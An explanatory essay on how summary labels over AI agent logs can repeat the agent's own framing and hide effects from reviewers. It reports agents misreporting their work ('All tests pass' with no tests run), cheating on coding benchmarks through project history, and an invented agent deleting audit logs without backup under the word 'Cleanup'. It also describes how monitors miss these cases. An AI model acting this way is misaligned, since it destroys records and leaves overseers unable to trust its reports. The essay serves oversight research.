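# Segment labels that inherit an AI agent's own framing of its actions

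## Agent logs, segments and the labels put on them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It runs commands, edits files or searches the web, then uses the results to choose its next action. The software around the model, called the harness, passes on the calls and keeps a log. The person responsible for a long run rarely reads the whole log. Instead, a program or a second language model divides the log into segments and gives each one a short label, and the person reads the labels.

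Segment labels can mislead when they come from the agent's own description of its work. If an agent deletes audit logs, the records of who did what on a system, and describes this as tidying up, the summary may label that segment "Cleanup". The reviewer then has no particular reason to look further.

### What a trajectory contains and who writes it

A trajectory is the full record of a run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists the usual contents as the task instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. *Marathoner* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a model for very long tasks, represents much the same record as a sequence, (τ₀, a₀, o₀, …, τₙ, A), where τ is a thought, a an action, o an observation and A the final answer.

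The parts of an agent log come from different sources. The user writes the instruction. The agent writes the thoughts, messages and final answer, and chooses the tool calls. The environment, the computer system the agent works in, produces the outputs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) make a similar distinction in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. They class the agent's plan and closing report as narration, but not the list of executed tool calls, because the harness, not the agent, records each call as it happens.

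Narration is everything the agent writes in the trajectory to explain itself, including its reasoning, messages, code comments, commit messages (notes saved with code changes) and final report. Some of it is inside tool calls, because many command-line tools for agents have a field where the agent briefly describes the command for the user. One call can therefore hold both a command and a description of it, and the description doesn't affect what the command does.

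*GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of logs from agents working on the code-hosting site GitHub, includes an excerpt in which an agent had to sort an incoming issue and post a summary. One step is titled "Publish triage summary", but the environment's response shows that a rule denied permission to run the tool. The agent then wrote that it would try another approach, and later reported success. The title of the failed step describes what the command was meant to do, so only the environment's response shows that the step published nothing.

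Agent logs vary in how they mark who wrote what. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, a standard file format for trajectories, attributes each step to the system, the user or the agent. An agent step has separate fields for the message, the reasoning, the tool calls and the observation, so a tool's output sits inside a step whose source is "agent". In the convention described in Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a page of developer documentation, the model sets the command, the developer's application runs it, and the results go back to the model in a "user" message. *HISR* (2026), a training method that rewards agents segment by segment, uses a prompt that specifies that "user" means the environment. In *GH-AWTrace*, the file whose name ends in "agent.txt" holds the whole job log. A program that relied on these names alone could easily mistake a tool's output for a statement by a person or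 by the agent.

In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose cryptographically signed records of agent sessions, linked to logs that store the prompt, the agent's thought, the tool call with its arguments, the result and the reply as separate events. A valid signature establishes who wrote the record and preserves what it says, but they are clear that it does not show that the claims inside are true.

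The narration is, or should be, about the environment state, which consists of the files, database records, settings and running processes that the agent can change. An effect is a change in that state caused by the agent's actions, and a side effect is an effect that was not requested in the task. Commands and outputs are evidence of effects, but a state diff is more direct evidence. It lists what was added, deleted or changed between two snapshots of the environment state.

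### Why reviewers read labels first

The simplest reason to divide a trajectory is its length. Zhang and colleagues' model can work for more than ten hours and make more than 1,000 tool calls on a hard task. The AI Security Institute collected 6,390 transcripts when it ran agents based on nine models on 71 hacking exercises, and many were as long as a novel.

Often nobody watched the run. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agent runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All of them had difficulty recovering what the agent had decided and why. The paper illustrates this with a researcher who returns in the morning to 46 experiments and 166 reports. The agent has narrowed six model families to two and adopted a scoring threshold that throws out partially correct answers. Both choices affect how the results should be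 read. The researcher could ask the agent about them, but only after learning that it had made them.

A segmenter, which is a program or language model, cuts the run into segments, each a series of consecutive steps that the summary treats as one phase. It gives each segment a label, which is a short name or sentence. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefit with three agents that had failed at the same deployment task. They left 489 operations and 4.6 million tokens of transcript, which would take hours to read. After segmentation, the label "diagnose authentication" covered 46% of the tokens but only 21% of the operations. That pointed directly to the problem: the agents had kept retrying variants of one login method and had never fixed the credentials.

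People tend to read labeled logs from the top down. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, observed eight experienced users of coding agents as they worked with VibeTrace, a tool that displays an agent's steps as a graph. The users typically began with the conversation, used the task overview to find the relevant segment and then inspected the details there, rather than following the whole run. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) draws a matching design principle from earlier research, that tools should show an overview first and individual steps on demand, and notes that extra detail can make an agent's behavior harder to understand.

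Some evidence suggests that a structured view helps. In a controlled test by Yan and colleagues, 20 people answered questions about ten excerpts from agent runs. They got 95% right with a graph, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the ordinary log, taking about 100 seconds. But the graph showed types of action and marked failures in red, so the result is evidence for that display, not for named phases.

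Collapsing details can also make it harder for users to see what an agent did. In *Code changes made when building a plan are hidden in chat*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, zanawar reported the hidden changes as a fault. A reply explained that the editor hid them on purpose, because agents now work for longer on their own and so many changes would be hard to read. The thread also includes a complaint that it had become hard to know whether the agent had changed anything at all.

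Labels affect which steps reviewers open. An error or an odd phrase gives a reviewer a reason to open a segment, while a familiar, harmless-sounding phrase gives none. Two sets of user studies suggest that people are not suspicious enough to make up for this, although neither tested segment labels. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced silent defects, and were often highly confident even when they missed them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) is closer to the case of segment labels, because its participants read a list of an agent's steps with summaries in between. They missed small errors that had a large impact, and a reviewer who reads only the label "Cleanup" has less information than they did.

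A language model can replace the human reviewer. This model judge reads evidence about a run and gives a verdict, such as success or harm. Most of the relevant experiments measured these verdicts on whole runs, so applying their results to segment labels is an inference.

### Inherited and effect-grounded labels

An invented example makes the difference between the two kinds of label concrete. An agent must repair a nightly job on a server with a full disk. It takes twelve steps:

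- In steps 1–4 it diagnoses the problem.
- In steps 5–8 it frees space. Before step 5 it writes that it is cleaning up old files. It deletes 212 cache files (2.1 GB), and in step 7 it also deletes 28 audit-log files (40 MB) with no backup.
- In steps 9–12 it reruns the job.

The audit logs account for less than 2% of the space that the agent freed, so deleting them contributed very little to the task. Their loss is a side effect, and it may be permanent if there is no backup.

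A segmenter that relies on the sentence before step 5 will label steps 5–8 "Cleanup". This is an inherited label, which takes its description of the segment from the agent's narration instead of the segment's effects. An effect-grounded label is based on the executed commands, their recorded results or the observed change in state. For the same four steps, it would be "Deleted 212 cache files and 28 audit-log files".

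Inherited and effect-grounded labels differ in where they come from, not in whether they are true. If the agent had deleted only the cache files, "Cleanup" would still be an inherited label, but an accurate one. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to imagine that the agent ran the same commands but described them differently, say as "removing caches and logs". The new description would change an inherited label but not an effect-grounded one.

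Developers seem to want effect-grounded labels. The 12 developers Yan and colleagues interviewed questioned the reliability of summaries written by agents and preferred accounts based on observable actions and states. But the effect-grounded label in the example leaves out why the agent deleted anything, so a reviewer who reads only that label does not learn that a full disk had stopped the nightly job.

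The example is invented but plausible. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a very similar one in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* to illustrate their benchmark for monitors of software agents. In their example, an agent deletes saved data during a session cleanup, although the user may have needed the data kept. They note that the evidence for such a decision is easy to miss because it is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

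The agent need not be deceptive for this to happen. It may have selected files by age, found that the audit logs were old, and sincerely described them as old files. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that their data from real sessions do not show intent, and that an agent may well have believed the unsupported things it reported. Either way, the label "Cleanup" hides the loss of the audit logs from the reviewer.

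### Three ways for a label to be wrong

Sometimes the agent's account is false and the label repeats it. If the agent had written that it was removing only cache files, and the label were "Removed cache files only", the label would contradict the record of step 7. Real accounts contain such claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, for example, found "All tests pass" in a session where no test had run. A false claim is the easiest fault to establish, at least when the trajectory contains the relevant commands and results.

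A label can also give a true purpose and omit an important effect. "Freed disk space" is accurate for steps 5–8 but doesn't mention the audit logs. An omission is a fault only if the missing effect would have made the reviewer open the steps, because a label is short and has to leave out nearly everything. Even final reports, which have much more room, leave out most actions. Across the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could score, the average report referred to about one action in eleven. Deciding which effects would have made the reviewer open the steps requires a judgment about importance that can't be read off a list of commands.

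A label can also use a mild word for a serious effect. "Tidied up the audit logs" mentions the right files, and someone could defend it as loosely true, but few readers would gather from it that the files no longer exist. Checking the label against a list of deleted files does not quite settle whether "tidied up" is a fair description of permanent deletion.

The label "Cleanup" in the example omits what was deleted and uses a mild word for the deletion, and correcting one problem doesn't correct the other. "Cleanup of cache files and audit logs" names what was deleted but still makes the deletion sound routine. "Deleted old files" makes the action clear, but the reviewer still doesn't learn that the files included audit logs.

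## What segmenters read and what they are asked to name

A segmenter may call steps 5–8 of the disk-space example "Cleanup" or list the deleted files, depending mostly on what it reads and what it is asked to name. Several research groups have published their prompts, but few wrote them for human reviewers. Most wanted units for training a model or comparing agents, where a label that would mislead a reviewer may do no harm. A developer who needs a segmenter for review will probably still write a similar prompt.

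### Segmenting by what the agent intends

The training method in *HISR* uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to divide the runs of household and shopping agents into segments. GPT-4o reads the whole run, including the agent's thought before each action. It is told to start a new segment when the agent's "high-level intention", sub-goal or strategy changes, or when something significant happens in the environment. It then explains each boundary in a sentence or two and lists the turns in each segment. Training uses only the division into turns, so the segments' names don't affect it.

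Some segment names in the published examples state a purpose. In one example, the agent is carrying a clean apple that it must put in a microwave. Its action is "open microwave 1", but the segment is named "Preparing the microwave". This is harmless, but it gives the reason for opening the door instead of the action. In a laundry task, the agent picks up a basket and walks to the dining room, and it speculates in its thought that this might help it find the washing machine. That segment is named "Grabbing the basket and moving toward the washing machine", although no observation shows that the dining room was any closer to the machine. The record doesn't show whether the purpose came from the thought or GPT-4o inferred it from the task.

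A segmenter that reads thoughts doesn't always copy them, though. Later in the laundry run, the agent puts the basket on top of the machine and then writes as if it had put the clothes inside. No action did that. The names of these segments are "Placing the basket on the washing machine" and "Closing and turning on the washing machine", which follow the actions and don't repeat the false claim. (They also don't tell the reader that the machine was apparently empty.)

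Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, label the narration itself. They compare customer-service agents built on 18 models, looking for signs that one model learned from another's output. A Gemini model assigns each thought and each reply to one of five intents, such as "execution" or "verification", with the neighboring tool calls as context. The prompt requires the reason for each choice to rest on observable content, without speculation. Because that content is the agent's own text rather than the effects of its actions, the Gemini model could follow the rule perfectly and still repeat the agent's mistake. Another rule says that a text that does several things should be labeled by its main purpose, so the label would leave out a side effect such as the loss of audit logs.

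A later prompt in the same pipeline compares the agent's words with its actions. It lists cases in which the agent announced one tool but called another, used different parameters than announced, never made the announced call, or made a call it hadn't announced. Yang and colleagues treat these mismatches as behavioral fingerprints of a model but don't go back and revise the intent labels.

A fixed list of names limits how much of the agent's wording can reach the label. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used a language model to assign each turn of a software agent's run to one of five stages taken from the agent's instructions. The agent can't add a label such as "harmless tidying", but its narration may still affect which stage the model picks. Stage names such as "edit the code" are also too general to show what a step deleted. *AgentLens* (2026) and *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*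 (2025) assign stages without a language model, using rules based on the type of action and the file it touches.

### Asking for results as well

For the very long runs of Marathoner, Zhang and colleagues use a prompt that covers both purpose and outcome. The segmenter, Qwen-3.8-Max, reads the whole run and groups consecutive actions that pursue the same intermediate objective into phases. For each phase, it fills in one field with the agent's primary objective, major actions and any reasoning visible in the log, and another with the concrete outcome. It must not infer achievements that the trajectory does not support, and it must describe failures as failures. A segmenter that followed these rules would not have reported the summary as published in the GitHub run where the environment denied permission.

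However, the prompt doesn't specify which parts of the trajectory count as support. The agent's messages are part of the trajectory, so a confident claim in one of them may be enough. Qwen must also focus on "consequential operations rather than routine commands", so it has to judge whether deleting some old files is routine, which a reviewer of the disk-space run would want to decide for themselves.

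These phase summaries can affect the agent's reward. In a second step, Qwen reads only the two fields for a phase and decides whether the phase contains an exceptionally valuable operation. It is told to answer no if the outcome field doesn't support the claimed improvement. If any phase in the second half of the run qualifies, the agent earns a bonus of 0.5, on top of the reward of 1 for passing all the tests. But Qwen wrote both fields from the same log, so this check can show only that they agree with each other. In principle, training could reward an agent for describing ordinary work as a breakthrough.

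Asking for outcomes helps less if the agent also wrote the description of them. *ReInAgent* (2025), a system that operates a phone, has a prompt for summarizing each subtask's objective and results. Its input includes the agent's plan for every step, and the field for an action's result may contain either feedback or a "reflection" on the action, so the summary could be based on the agent's opinion. The prompt in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (2025) has a cleaner template, in which the agent interacts with an object "resulting in" some outcome, but it leaves out "minor environmental details". That is reasonable in a small text-based game, but on a server those details may include a deleted file.

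Some summarizers describe what an agent did without stating its purpose. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), a parser extracts the action steps from the log, and a model then describes the observable actions and edits without inferring whether they were correct or what the agent was thinking. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) covers agents that control a computer through its screen. Its summarizer receives each action along with the screen before and after it, and describes the action and the visible changes. This is close to a state diff, but it covers only what the screen shows, so it would miss a file deleted in the background.

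### Segments that the agent names itself

The agent can also do the segmenting. Wei (2026), in *Trajectories That Segment Themselves*, instructs a coding agent to declare its hypothesis about the cause of a problem each time it adopts one. Each declaration opens a phase, which lasts until the next declaration or the end of the run. The declarations average 52 tokens and add only about 10% to what the agent writes.

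A declared label inherits the agent's framing by design, because it records what the agent believed. In one of Wei's runs, the agent was debugging an HTML-cleaning library that returned elements in reverse order. It declared four hypotheses. Its own checks failed under two of them. Another passed its check, but the agent abandoned it anyway and found the real cause only under the last one. The mistaken hypotheses are valuable to Wei, who wants training data about how agents correct themselves. A reviewer would learn from them what the agent was investigating, but not what it changed.

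Wei also deleted the declarations, along with every copy of the hypotheses elsewhere in the text, and asked a model to match each block of actions to the hypothesis behind it. The model got 48.4% right, against 22.2% by chance. With the declarations left in, it scored 57.6%, because it could find the hypothesis by matching strings. A simple measure of word overlap, with no language model, scored 35.3% on the scrubbed blocks, so the agent's ideas leave traces in the vocabulary of the remaining record. Many of those traces must simply reflect what the agent did, since an agent that suspects a function will open the file containing it.

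In another test, Wei marked the boundaries in 13 runs from the commands and their outputs, with neutral descriptions of the commands as a reading aid. Wei's 62 marks matched 24 of the 40 declared boundaries, while 62 random marks would have matched about 11.5. Wei knew the criterion and was not a disinterested reader, but was also unfamiliar with the code, so an expert might do better. Changes of intention seem to be roughly visible in commands. Neither test measured the names a segmenter would give the phases.

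### How narration reaches the label

The simplest way for a label to inherit the agent's framing is for the segmenter to read the agent's narration. GPT-4o in *HISR* and Qwen in the Marathoner pipeline both read the agent's thoughts alongside its actions, and neither prompt includes an instruction to give one more weight as evidence.

Narration also tends to have the form of a label already. Shell commands are long and full of paths and options, while the agent's messages are in plain English and often come just where a new phase begins. Zhang and colleagues print excerpts from an 872-step Marathoner run in which the agent writes "Task #5: DAG blocks registry" immediately before it starts that task. A segmenter could copy that message as the segment's label.

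If the prompt asks for an intention, the agent's explanation is the obvious place to find it, because a command shows what the agent did but only sometimes why. A segmenter that uses the agent's stated reason is following its instructions, and its label may be a fair statement of purpose. The label becomes misleading when a reader takes it as a description of the action's effects.

The agent's framing is hardest to remove from the commands themselves. In the Marathoner run, the agent wrote a description for each shell command, and these descriptions would remain in the log even if a developer removed every thought and message. One of them is "Smoke test control-flow round trip" (a smoke test is a quick check that something basically works), but the script crashed with an error.

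Agents can also make claims in code comments. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) reproduces an edit by an agent working on deliberately unsolvable coding tasks. The agent added code to keep track of certain objects, with a comment saying that this matched "historical tests". Zhong and colleagues point out that there were no such tests. A summarizer that read only the edit would still have seen the agent's false justification.

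Even the environment's output can contain the agent's claims. At step 385 of the Marathoner run, after part of the code compiled, the agent used a task-list tool to mark three tasks as completed, including converting the new internal objects back into Python objects. The tool returned a message that the status had been updated, which confirmed only that the list had changed. At step 508 the agent was still fixing that conversion. Similarly, if the agent writes a script called "cleanup.sh" that prints "Cleanup complete", both the command and its output repeat the agent's framing.

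Rewording the prompt can remove the request for a motive or add an instruction to distrust the agent, as Zhong and colleagues do in a prompt for detecting cheating, where the model must evaluate "what the code actually does". But the segmenter can still copy the agent's narration. Filtering the input is more thorough because it can remove thoughts and messages, as well as command descriptions if the log keeps them in a separate field. Comments are harder to filter because they are part of the edit, and sometimes a reviewer should see a misleading comment. File names have to stay so that labels can report which files the agent deleted.

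Nobody seems to know how much each route matters. No published study appears to have varied an agent's narration while keeping its commands and results fixed, then measured the segment labels. The closest experiments test model judges' verdicts on whole runs. A developer could do the missing study without much difficulty by giving a segmenter three versions of the disk-space run, one with the original sentence about old files, one with a sentence about "removing caches and logs", and one with no explanation, and counting how often the label mentions the audit logs.

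### A summarizer that does not see the reasoning

Hodoscope helps people find misbehavior they didn't know to look for. It summarizes every action in a large set of runs, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights regions where one group of agents is unusually common. The summarizer works from a tool call and the environment's response, without the rest of the run, so its labels describe single actions rather than segments.

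For each action, a language model (GPT-5.2 by default) writes two lines of about ten words, one giving the action and the other giving the "inferred motivation", starting with "For". If an action failed, the summary must reflect that. One example in the prompt is a command to move a file that doesn't exist, for which a good summary begins "Failed to move example file". This would prevent the mistake in the GitHub run.

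For successful actions, however, the summarizer must not report the content of the output, whether that is code, search results or log text. It must also leave out file paths and the names of libraries, modules and functions. These rules make sense for Hodoscope because the same kind of action in two different projects must produce nearly the same summary. Otherwise the map would group actions by project. When Zhong and colleagues left the summaries out, a reviewer following Hodoscope's suggested order would reach the first confirmed misbehavior in one set of runs at about the 31st action instead of the 3rd. In two other sets, it moved from 1st to 3rd and from 4th to 8th. The reviewer can click any point on the map to see the original command.

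These summaries would be much less safe as labels for someone reviewing a single run. The rule about failures doesn't help with harmful actions that succeed, such as the deletion of the audit logs. The summarizer must also omit the path that identified them as audit logs.

Asking for a motive creates another problem, because Hodoscope's summarizer doesn't see the agent's reasoning and has to guess the motive from the command and the response. The natural guess is the usual reason for running that command. Removing the agent's narration while still asking for a motive may just replace the agent's explanation with a conventional one.

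### Inherited framing and assumed purpose

Zhong and colleagues describe a small test in which a model made this kind of guess. SWE-bench is a benchmark in which agents must fix known bugs in real software. Some agents ran "git log", a command that lists past changes to a project, and found the official fix there. The researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and asked whether anything about the agent's behavior was suspicious. It called the lookup "a routine investigation step". When they described the known exploit and asked again, the model recognized the action as a problem.

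This is one action and one model, which newer models have since overtaken, and Zhong and colleagues measured a verdict, not a segment label. The first answer wasn't absurd, because programmers run "git log" all the time. It was cheating here only because the history contained the answer and the agent was looking for it. Still, a segmenter might have written "a routine investigation step" too, and the agent didn't need to argue for that description.

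Such lookups can greatly affect scores. Using Hodoscope, Zhong and colleagues found that agents could recover the original code from the project history in another benchmark, Commit0. After the maintainers closed the loophole, one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

Inherited framing differs from assumed purpose, where the segmenter gives a command its most common explanation regardless of what the agent wrote. The label alone may not show which one occurred, because an agent's description of deleting old files and the usual reason for deleting them both suggest "Cleanup". Removing the agent's narration and labeling the segment again would usually show the difference, since a label that stays the same probably reflects an assumption.

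Filtering out the narration can fix only inherited framing, and it could make assumed purposes more common, because agents sometimes explain their misbehavior openly. In one Hodoscope example, an agent reports adding code to support a test's specific expectation of "peculiar behavior". Without this account, a summarizer might see an ordinary edit to a source file.

Another option is to tell the model what to look for, which worked in the "git log" test. But someone has to know about the exploit first, and examples don't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a prompt for model judges and measured how well the judges ranked cheating runs above honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.619 to 0.684. GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, got worse, from 0.967 to 0.926, perhaps because the examples narrowed its attention.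 For segment labels, a simpler alternative is not to ask for a purpose at all.

### The disk-space run under different prompts

Suppose the command in step 7 names the audit-log directory, selects files there by age and prints nothing, and step 8 checks free space. The labels below are illustrations worked out by hand from the published instructions, not model output.

| Instructions modeled on | Plausible label | Mentions the audit logs? |
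|---|---|---|
| *HISR*: changes of intention | "Cleaning up old files" | No |
| Zhang and colleagues: objective and outcome | "Free disk space for the nightly job; 2.1 GB recovered" | Not necessarily |
| Wei: the agent's declared hypothesis | "The job fails because the disk is full" | No |
| Zhong and colleagues: action and motive, step 7 only | "Deleted old files from a directory / For freeing disk space" | Probably not |
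| *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*: observable actions | "Deleted cache files and old files in the audit-log directory" | Yes |

The intention-based instructions affect a segment's boundaries as well as its name. The agent is still trying to free space in step 7, so its intention hasn't changed and deleting the audit logs doesn't get its own segment. *HISR*'s prompt also allows a boundary at a significant event, but the segmenter would have to classify the deletion as significant.

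The label with an outcome is perhaps the most instructive, because everything in it is true and supported by the output of step 8, yet it omits the audit logs. The logs took up only 40 MB, so the recovered space rounds to 2.1 GB with or without them. They are missing because "outcome" ordinarily means progress toward the objective. For the label to mention them, the prompt has to include a question about what the steps deleted, overwrote or sent elsewhere, whether or not this served the objective.

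Even a segmenter that ignores the agent's narration can report only what the log contains. The command shows the directory and the age limit, but it printed nothing, so the log doesn't show that 28 files matched. If the agent had searched the whole disk for files over a certain age, the command would not have shown that it deleted audit logs, and the segmenter could not have written a better label than "Deleted old files".

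## How shortening and merging remove the source of a claim

In the disk-space run, the agent wrote before step 5 that it was cleaning up old files. A careful summary would be "The agent said it was cleaning up old files". A summarizer with a little less room might write "Cleaned up old files", and one with room for only one word might write "Cleanup".

Edits that look harmless can turn a report of the agent's claim into a statement of fact. The label "The agent said it was cleaning up old files" is true as long as the agent said so. Shortened to "Cleaned up old files", it becomes a claim about the server, and a reader can't tell that the agent is its only source. Shortened again to "Cleanup", it also omits what changed, so a reviewer has very little to check.

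*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) calls the loss of a claim's source "factwashing". Kwon presents a tool that compares what an AI system writes into its memory with the original conversation. In the paper's opening example, a user tells an agent that someone said Alice was promoted. The memory system records as fact that Alice now has administrator status, and a later step gives her access she never had. Turning a promotion into administrator status is arguably a second mistake. Kwon points out that factuality metrics score such rewrites as correct because the claim appears in the conversation. A developer who tested a segmenter with one of those metrics would miss the problem.

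### Details that summaries leave out

The largest audit of what summaries lose, *Spot the BlindSpots* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2025), had 20 language models summarize 2,500 real contact-center calls. Its method, BlindSpot, labels every turn of a call and every statement in its summary along 15 dimensions, such as topic, sentiment and the type of action the service representative took. Coverage is the share of the call's labels that also appear in the summary. The fidelity gap measures shifts in emphasis as ½ Σ|P(c) − Q(c)|, where P(c) is the share of turns with label c and Q(c) is the share of summary statements with that label. The gap is 0 when every label has the same share in the summary as in the call.

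On average, the summaries covered 54% of the types of specific detail in a call, such as account numbers, dates and products, and 67% of the types of action the representative took. Because BlindSpot counts types, a summary that gives one of five dates gets full credit for dates, so the summaries probably left out a larger share of the individual details. Models that compressed the calls more also shifted the emphasis more (a correlation of 0.72).

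Ordinary quality ratings didn't reveal much of this. GPT-4o gave one model's summaries an average of 4.85 out of 5, although they were among the worst at keeping events in order. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues then used a prompt to warn nine of the models about the known omissions. Average coverage rose by 3.6 percentage points, but most of the models wrote longer summaries and GPT-4o's ratings fell. Segment labels have to be short, so they leave little room for that fix.

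Losses like these turn "Cleaned up old files" into "Cleanup". BlindSpot doesn't show that summaries lose the source of a claim. Coverage of speakers was 98%, which means only that the summaries drew on both the customer and the representative. A summary could draw on both and still state a customer's complaint as fact.

### Reported claims that become facts

Other studies do show this loss. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents about the proposed US ban on TikTok and asked questions a reporter might ask. The tools rarely invented names or numbers, but they did turn attributed opinions into general statements. For example, a senator's view from a hearing became an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Of 40 responses, 12 contained unsupported content, but Hagar and colleagues report no separate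 count for lost attribution.

Models also tend to make claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most raised the expressed certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When told to preserve certainty, the models raised and lowered it about equally often, but about 40% of their rewrites of scientific findings still changed it. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that compressing the transcripts of Japanese videos also tended to remove conversational hedges. Agents' hedges are probably closer to these than to the hedges in a journal article.

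Repeated rewriting can make this worse, which matters if a segmenter builds labels in layers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences, 20% had inflated certainty after one pass and 40% after five. With scientific findings, however, nearly all the change came in the first pass.

Agent memory is closer to segment labeling, because a memory system also reduces a long record to short notes. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on ten hedged remarks. Both rewrote all ten as unhedged facts. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), Hu studied messages passed between the parts of an agent system, each containing a claim explicitly marked as unverified. Ordinary summarizers lost the unverified status in 10–13% of their outputs. Models that compressed the messages into memory notes lost it in 36–90%, depending on the model. These were small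 open models, and stronger ones may do better.

How an attribution is written affects whether it survives shortening. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested 60 claims written in two ways, with the source and certainty either in labeled fields or in a parenthesis, by having models compress them under very tight word limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the claim's status in 30.3% of cases with fields and 14.4% with parentheses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% and 40.8%. Making the parenthesis longer didn't help. Agent logs often already have a field for each message's author, so a segmenter could pass that field on instead of relying on the words "the agent said".

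Keeping the source in a label may not be enough to make a language model cautious about the claim. In the tests for *Manufactured Confidence*, most models acted on a false claim about as readily when the prompt attributed it to a user as when the prompt stated it outright. They were much more careful when the claim was worded tentatively. A language model that reads "The agent said it removed only old files" might be little more cautious than one that reads "Removed only old files", though a human reviewer may react differently.

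### From conversations to agent logs

These studies measured summaries, rewritten sentences and stored notes, not segment labels or model judges' verdicts on whole runs. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues warn against applying their findings beyond contact centers. Rates also vary a lot with the material. Kwon found factwashing common in conversational hearsay and rare in business email.

An agent log contains commands and outputs next to the narration, so a segmenter can often look up what happened instead of relying on the agent's claim. In a conversation transcript, a caller's claim that a parcel never arrived is usually the only evidence about the parcel.

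Two other differences point the opposite way. The agent is usually describing its own actions, so "The agent said it deleted the files" and "The agent deleted the files" are nearly the same sentence, and dropping "said" feels like good editing. Labels are also much shorter than call summaries. The summaries in the BlindSpot audit were about 24 times shorter than the calls, but a two-word label may stand for thousands of words of log. The link between compression and bias comes from comparing 20 models at ordinary summary lengths, so we can't use it to estimate how much a label would lose. We can reasonably expect the same kinds of loss in segment labels, but not the same percentages.

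### How a map-reduce pipeline builds layers

A long trajectory may not fit into a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. A common solution is map-reduce summarization, in which a model summarizes pieces of the text separately (the map step) and then a model combines the results (the reduce step). *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (CodeArts Model Team, 2026) applies this to software agents in a system called STITCH, which picks out good stretches of agent runs as training data.

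STITCH first cuts the trajectory into batches. It avoids cutting between a tool call and its output, because a model that saw only one of them could easily misjudge the step. It is safe to cut after an output or when a new user instruction arrives. Once a batch reaches a minimum length, STITCH cuts at the next safe place, or at a maximum length if it finds none.

A model then reads the batches in order. For batch Bₖ it also receives mₖ₋₁, a short memory of what came before:

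(Sₖ, mₖ) = f_map(Bₖ, mₖ₋₁)

Here Sₖ is a list of segments and mₖ is the updated memory. Each segment has a summary, which includes its first and last step and its intent, and a score from 1 to 10 for the agent's reasoning and efficiency. In the reduce step, STITCH puts all the segments together and evaluates the whole run from them:

E = f_reduce(S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₖ), where k is now the last batch.

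The reduce step doesn't read the trajectory. That is a reasonable shortcut for choosing training data, but the same design would be risky for review, because an agent that deleted the audit logs efficiently could get a good score.

The carried memory can also spread the agent's framing. Suppose a batch ends after step 6 of the disk-space run, so that the agent's sentence about old files is in one batch and the deletion of the audit logs is in the next. If the memory reads "cleaning up old files", the model processes step 7 with that description already in its context and no sign that it came from the agent. This follows from the design and is not a measured result. Dropping the memory would create a different problem, since the model might lack the context to explain why the agent was deleting anything.

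### What a higher label cannot recover

Suppose two disk-space runs are identical except that the agent leaves the audit logs alone in one of them. If the lower-level label is "Cleaned up old files" in both, a model that writes the higher-level label only from lower-level ones receives the same input for both runs, so it can only guess whether the agent touched the audit logs. A better model or prompt at the higher level can't change this, because the input no longer contains that information.

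*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) shows how much can be lost in a single step. The experiment put 2,000 facts about drugs into Claude's context, compressed them about 37-fold and asked about 20 of them. Claude answered 8 correctly and reported that the other 12 were missing. It noticed those gaps only because someone asked about those particular facts, and a reviewer who reads "Cleanup" has no reason to ask about audit logs.

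A higher-level label can give an inaccurate picture even when the label below it is accurate. Suppose the deletion commands in the disk-space run print every file name, and the segmenter labels steps 5–8 "Deleted 212 cache files (2.1 GB) and 28 audit-log files (40 MB)". A second-level label then has to cover all twelve steps in about the same space. The audit logs are about 12% of the deleted files and about 2% of the deleted data, so a model summarizing the bulk of the activity will probably write "Cleared 2.1 GB of cache files and reran the nightly job". This is true and based on an effect-grounded label, but it doesn't mention that audit logs were deleted.

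If a higher-level label omits the source of a claim but the label below it includes the source, a reviewer can still find it by opening the higher label and reading the lower one. If the lower label also omits it, as in "Cleaned up old files", the reviewer has to read the steps themselves to find out what happened. The omission is therefore more serious at the bottom level, even though more people will read the top one.

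An effect's share of files or bytes is a poor measure of how much it matters. If the agent had deleted one encryption key along with the 240 files, the key would have been 0.4% of the deleted files and almost none of the space. To avoid leaving out such a deletion, labeling needs a rule that keeps serious effects in the label whatever their size.

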